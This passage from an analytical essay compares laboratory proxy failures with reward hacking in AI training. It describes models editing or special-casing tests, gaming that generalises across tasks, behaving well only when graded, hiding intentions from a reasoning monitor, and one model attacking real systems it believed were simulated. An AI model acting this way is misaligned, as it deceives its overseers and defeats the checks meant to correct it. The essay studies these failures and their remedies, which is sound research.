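2. In laboratories, this selection has driven the measure and the goal apart.
3. The mechanism doesn't depend on what is being selected.
4. AI training will therefore tend to drive them apart too.

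Premise 1 is true of most training, though some rewards come close to the goal, such as winning a game when the aim is to win. The training algorithm corresponds to the Bayesian optimizer, and the trained model corresponds to the catalyst. Neither the optimizer nor the training algorithm has a model of its evaluator. The training algorithm receives a number and adjusts weights. The important difference is in what gets selected, because a language model, unlike a catalyst, can represent the test it passed.

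In AI training, unlike in the laboratory, a model may also fail to learn the objective it is trained on. Maier and colleagues point out that even a perfectly specified objective doesn't produce a model that satisfies it, because the model's capacity, its training data and the optimization are all limited. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The reward was sound, but the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. A film that passes 10 milliamperes has no learned rule that could differ from the objective, though it may still perform differently under other conditions.

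Premise 2 needs the word "sometimes". The evolved radio is a clear case, but the evidence on the manganese–titanium oxide is incomplete, and most of the A-Lab's errors had other causes. In other campaigns, such as SPINBOT's search for bright perovskite films, the proxy worked well. These cases are evidence that selection can cause a divergence, but they don't establish how often it does.

Premise 3 is partly right. The equation M = V + E and the geometry of a trade-off hold whether M is a current or a reward. But whether harder selection helps or harms depends on the kind of error and the width of the search, which differ between applications. A proof that one family of errors is dangerous can't show that a given reward model has such errors.

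The conclusion then follows only in a weak form, that AI training may make the reward and the goal diverge and that developers should check for this. Maier and colleagues argue for a stronger conclusion, that the severe kind of Goodhart effect is plausibly the default under strong optimization, that capable agents will then tend to resist correction, and that developers therefore need to limit optimization. Laboratory evidence gives little support to the claim that severe effects are the default, and in four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues the true reward never fell from its peak. Maier and colleagues' case for caution is stronger where nobody can measure the goal, because developers then wouldn't know that the true reward had passed its peak.

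### What strengthens the comparison

The two settings share some arithmetic, since part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores looks like the optimizer's curse.

Laboratory cases also show that a system can game a score without intent. This is clearer with the evolved radio than with a coding model that rewrites a test, where people can argue about whether the model meant to cheat. A developer who sees a hacked reward should therefore suspect the reward first, whatever else may be going on in the model.

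The third parallel is that a second proxy, added to fix the first, can fail too. The stability score for mixed oxides, ligand efficiency and Anthropic's reward for honesty were all sensible repairs, but each added a measure with its own weakness. This is probably the most practical lesson a developer could take from the laboratory, though such repairs can succeed, as Ada's second objective did.

### What weakens it

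A laboratory usually fixes its search space in advance. The hydrogen campaign allowed four metals and a range of temperatures, and no recipe could alter the software that divides current by area. The evolved radio is a partial exception because its board allowed connections whose effects nobody had foreseen, but even that circuit couldn't change how the computer calculated its score. A coding agent, by contrast, may be able to edit its tests, replace the grading function or look up the answer.

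Laboratory searches are also short, often under a hundred experiments, while the 2022 study sampled up to 60,000 answers for each prompt. A proxy's success in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that proxies will work in AI training.

The largest difference is that a trained model can carry a disposition to exploit its reward from one task to another, as the model trained on 80 hackable environments did. A catalyst chosen for a misleading current reading will not develop new ways to inflate the reading when a team moves it to another reactor. Laboratory errors spread only to similar recipes, through the surrogate model, and remeasuring those recipes with a sound instrument removes the error.

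Laboratory cases therefore can't provide evidence about deception, awareness of being tested, or whether gaming generalizes. A surface that roughens as it dissolves produces a misleading reading, but it has no representation of anyone's beliefs. Even the language models that chose experiments provide little evidence on these questions. Opus 5 planned for lucky readings, but openly and within the rules, and nobody trained it on the result.

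For these questions researchers have to study AI models directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader wants. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite. The second set reversed the preferences. The measure was

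grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader opposes it.

If the first copy used the style 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored the grader and followed the user would have a negative gap.

The team measured this gap in successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training, and it tended to grow as the run went on. In the late version, willingness to break a promise also depended strongly on whether the model believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. As a check, the team measured a model that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The beliefs were artificial and o3 is an older model, but experiments on films or enzymes could not have tested this question.

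### Whether laboratory remedies transfer

Several laboratory remedies have close counterparts in AI training. Anthropic's decision to discard three days of training corresponds to returning to an earlier film when the slow test gets worse. In the 2022 study, a penalty on moving far from the original model acted like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't raise the score attainable at a given distance. The penalty may also make hacking harder for a person to spot. Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with it still hacked but more often wrote reasoning that described an honest solution.

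Closed loops correct their surrogate models by measuring real samples each round. Developers can similarly collect fresh human judgments and retrain the reward model. If k rounds of retraining divide the distance d equally, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts a gain in the gold score of

βd ln k.

With β = 0.25 and d = 4, four rounds would add about 1.4. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds. It doesn't remove the part of the loss that comes from ordinary noise, and it also doesn't help if the people judging the answers are misled.

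Constraints transfer well from the laboratory to AI training where developers can enforce them. In ImpossibleBench, making the tests read-only stopped models from succeeding by editing them, but models could still write special cases for them. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, though it also lowered performance on the normal tasks. Training the model's character instead may not be enough. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to follow written values, then trained them on hackable coding tasks, and found that the character training did not prevent hacking.

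The confirmation test is the most valuable laboratory remedy and the hardest to transfer to AI training. For a finished program, it works much as it does for a film. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) rewards models with a leaky evaluator and uses a strict one only for auditing, so the difference between the two pass rates reveals hacking. A program can't detect which evaluator is running it unless a person or a model wrote it to check.

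Measuring a film in a 1,000-hour test doesn't make it last longer, so the result is evidence about other films made in the same way and used under the same conditions. The model that wrote the program, however, may recognize a test and behave as it expects the grader to want. Højmark and colleagues warn that a good score would then no longer distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only when graded. Making the test more accurate wouldn't solve this, because the score would already be a correct record of behavior that occurs only during tests.

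A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompts incorrectly stated that the models had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems, and clearer evidence that they were real changed its behavior little until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. When the company later recreated the situation as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models always said first that the environment was simulated, which was true, so their lower rate is hard to interpret.

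A falling hacking rate on a known test is similarly ambiguous. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems and Claude Opus 4.6 a rate of 45.0%. The newer model may hack less, or it may be better at recognizing an impossible problem as a test. These explanations predict different behavior on unfamiliar tasks, so a confirmation test would have to use such tasks.

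Developers can make the test harder to recognize, examine the model's internal activity, or audit versions saved earlier in training, when the model knew less about its graders. They can also read the model's written reasoning, but this check stops being independent once it becomes part of the training objective, a problem laboratory scientists would find familiar. Rogero cites work in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions while they continued reward hacking.

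One remedy, inoculation prompting, has no laboratory counterpart. Developers tell the model during training that hacking the reward is acceptable, so that when it hacks, it is following instructions rather than learning to defy them. Anthropic's 2025 study found that this reduced the spread from reward hacking to other misbehavior, though later work found gaps. The method can work only on something that interprets instructions, which suggests that AI training has some remedies, as well as some dangers, that laboratories don't.

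### Whether to use the analogy at all

The strongest argument for comparing laboratory proxy failures to reward hacking is that physical experiments can isolate the effect of selection. A chemist can run a catalyst until it fails, which is easier than measuring whether an AI assistant is good for its users over many years. A laboratory could select films on early current in one campaign and at random in another, test both sets for 1,000 hours, and repeat the comparison with a wider search. This would show how selection pressure and search width affect the divergence between proxy and goal, without disputes about motives or the goal itself. Few laboratories have run such comparisons, so this is mostly an argument for running them.

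The strongest objection to the analogy is that more direct evidence is now available. In 2018, a chemical example could help persuade a skeptic that rewards might go wrong. By late 2026, developers had published hacking rates, controlled training experiments and accounts of real break-ins, all more relevant to AI training than a dissolving catalyst. The analogy can also mislead. Readers who think of models as catalysts may trust a held-out test too much, and others may see every bad proxy as a small version of an AI takeover, which the chemistry does not support.

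The second case is stronger for judging how likely or severe reward hacking will be. The analogy is still useful for the narrower purpose of working out how much of a failure selection alone could explain. If a hacked reward resembles the film that spread past its disc, correcting the score may be enough. But there is no laboratory precedent for a model that behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is grading it.
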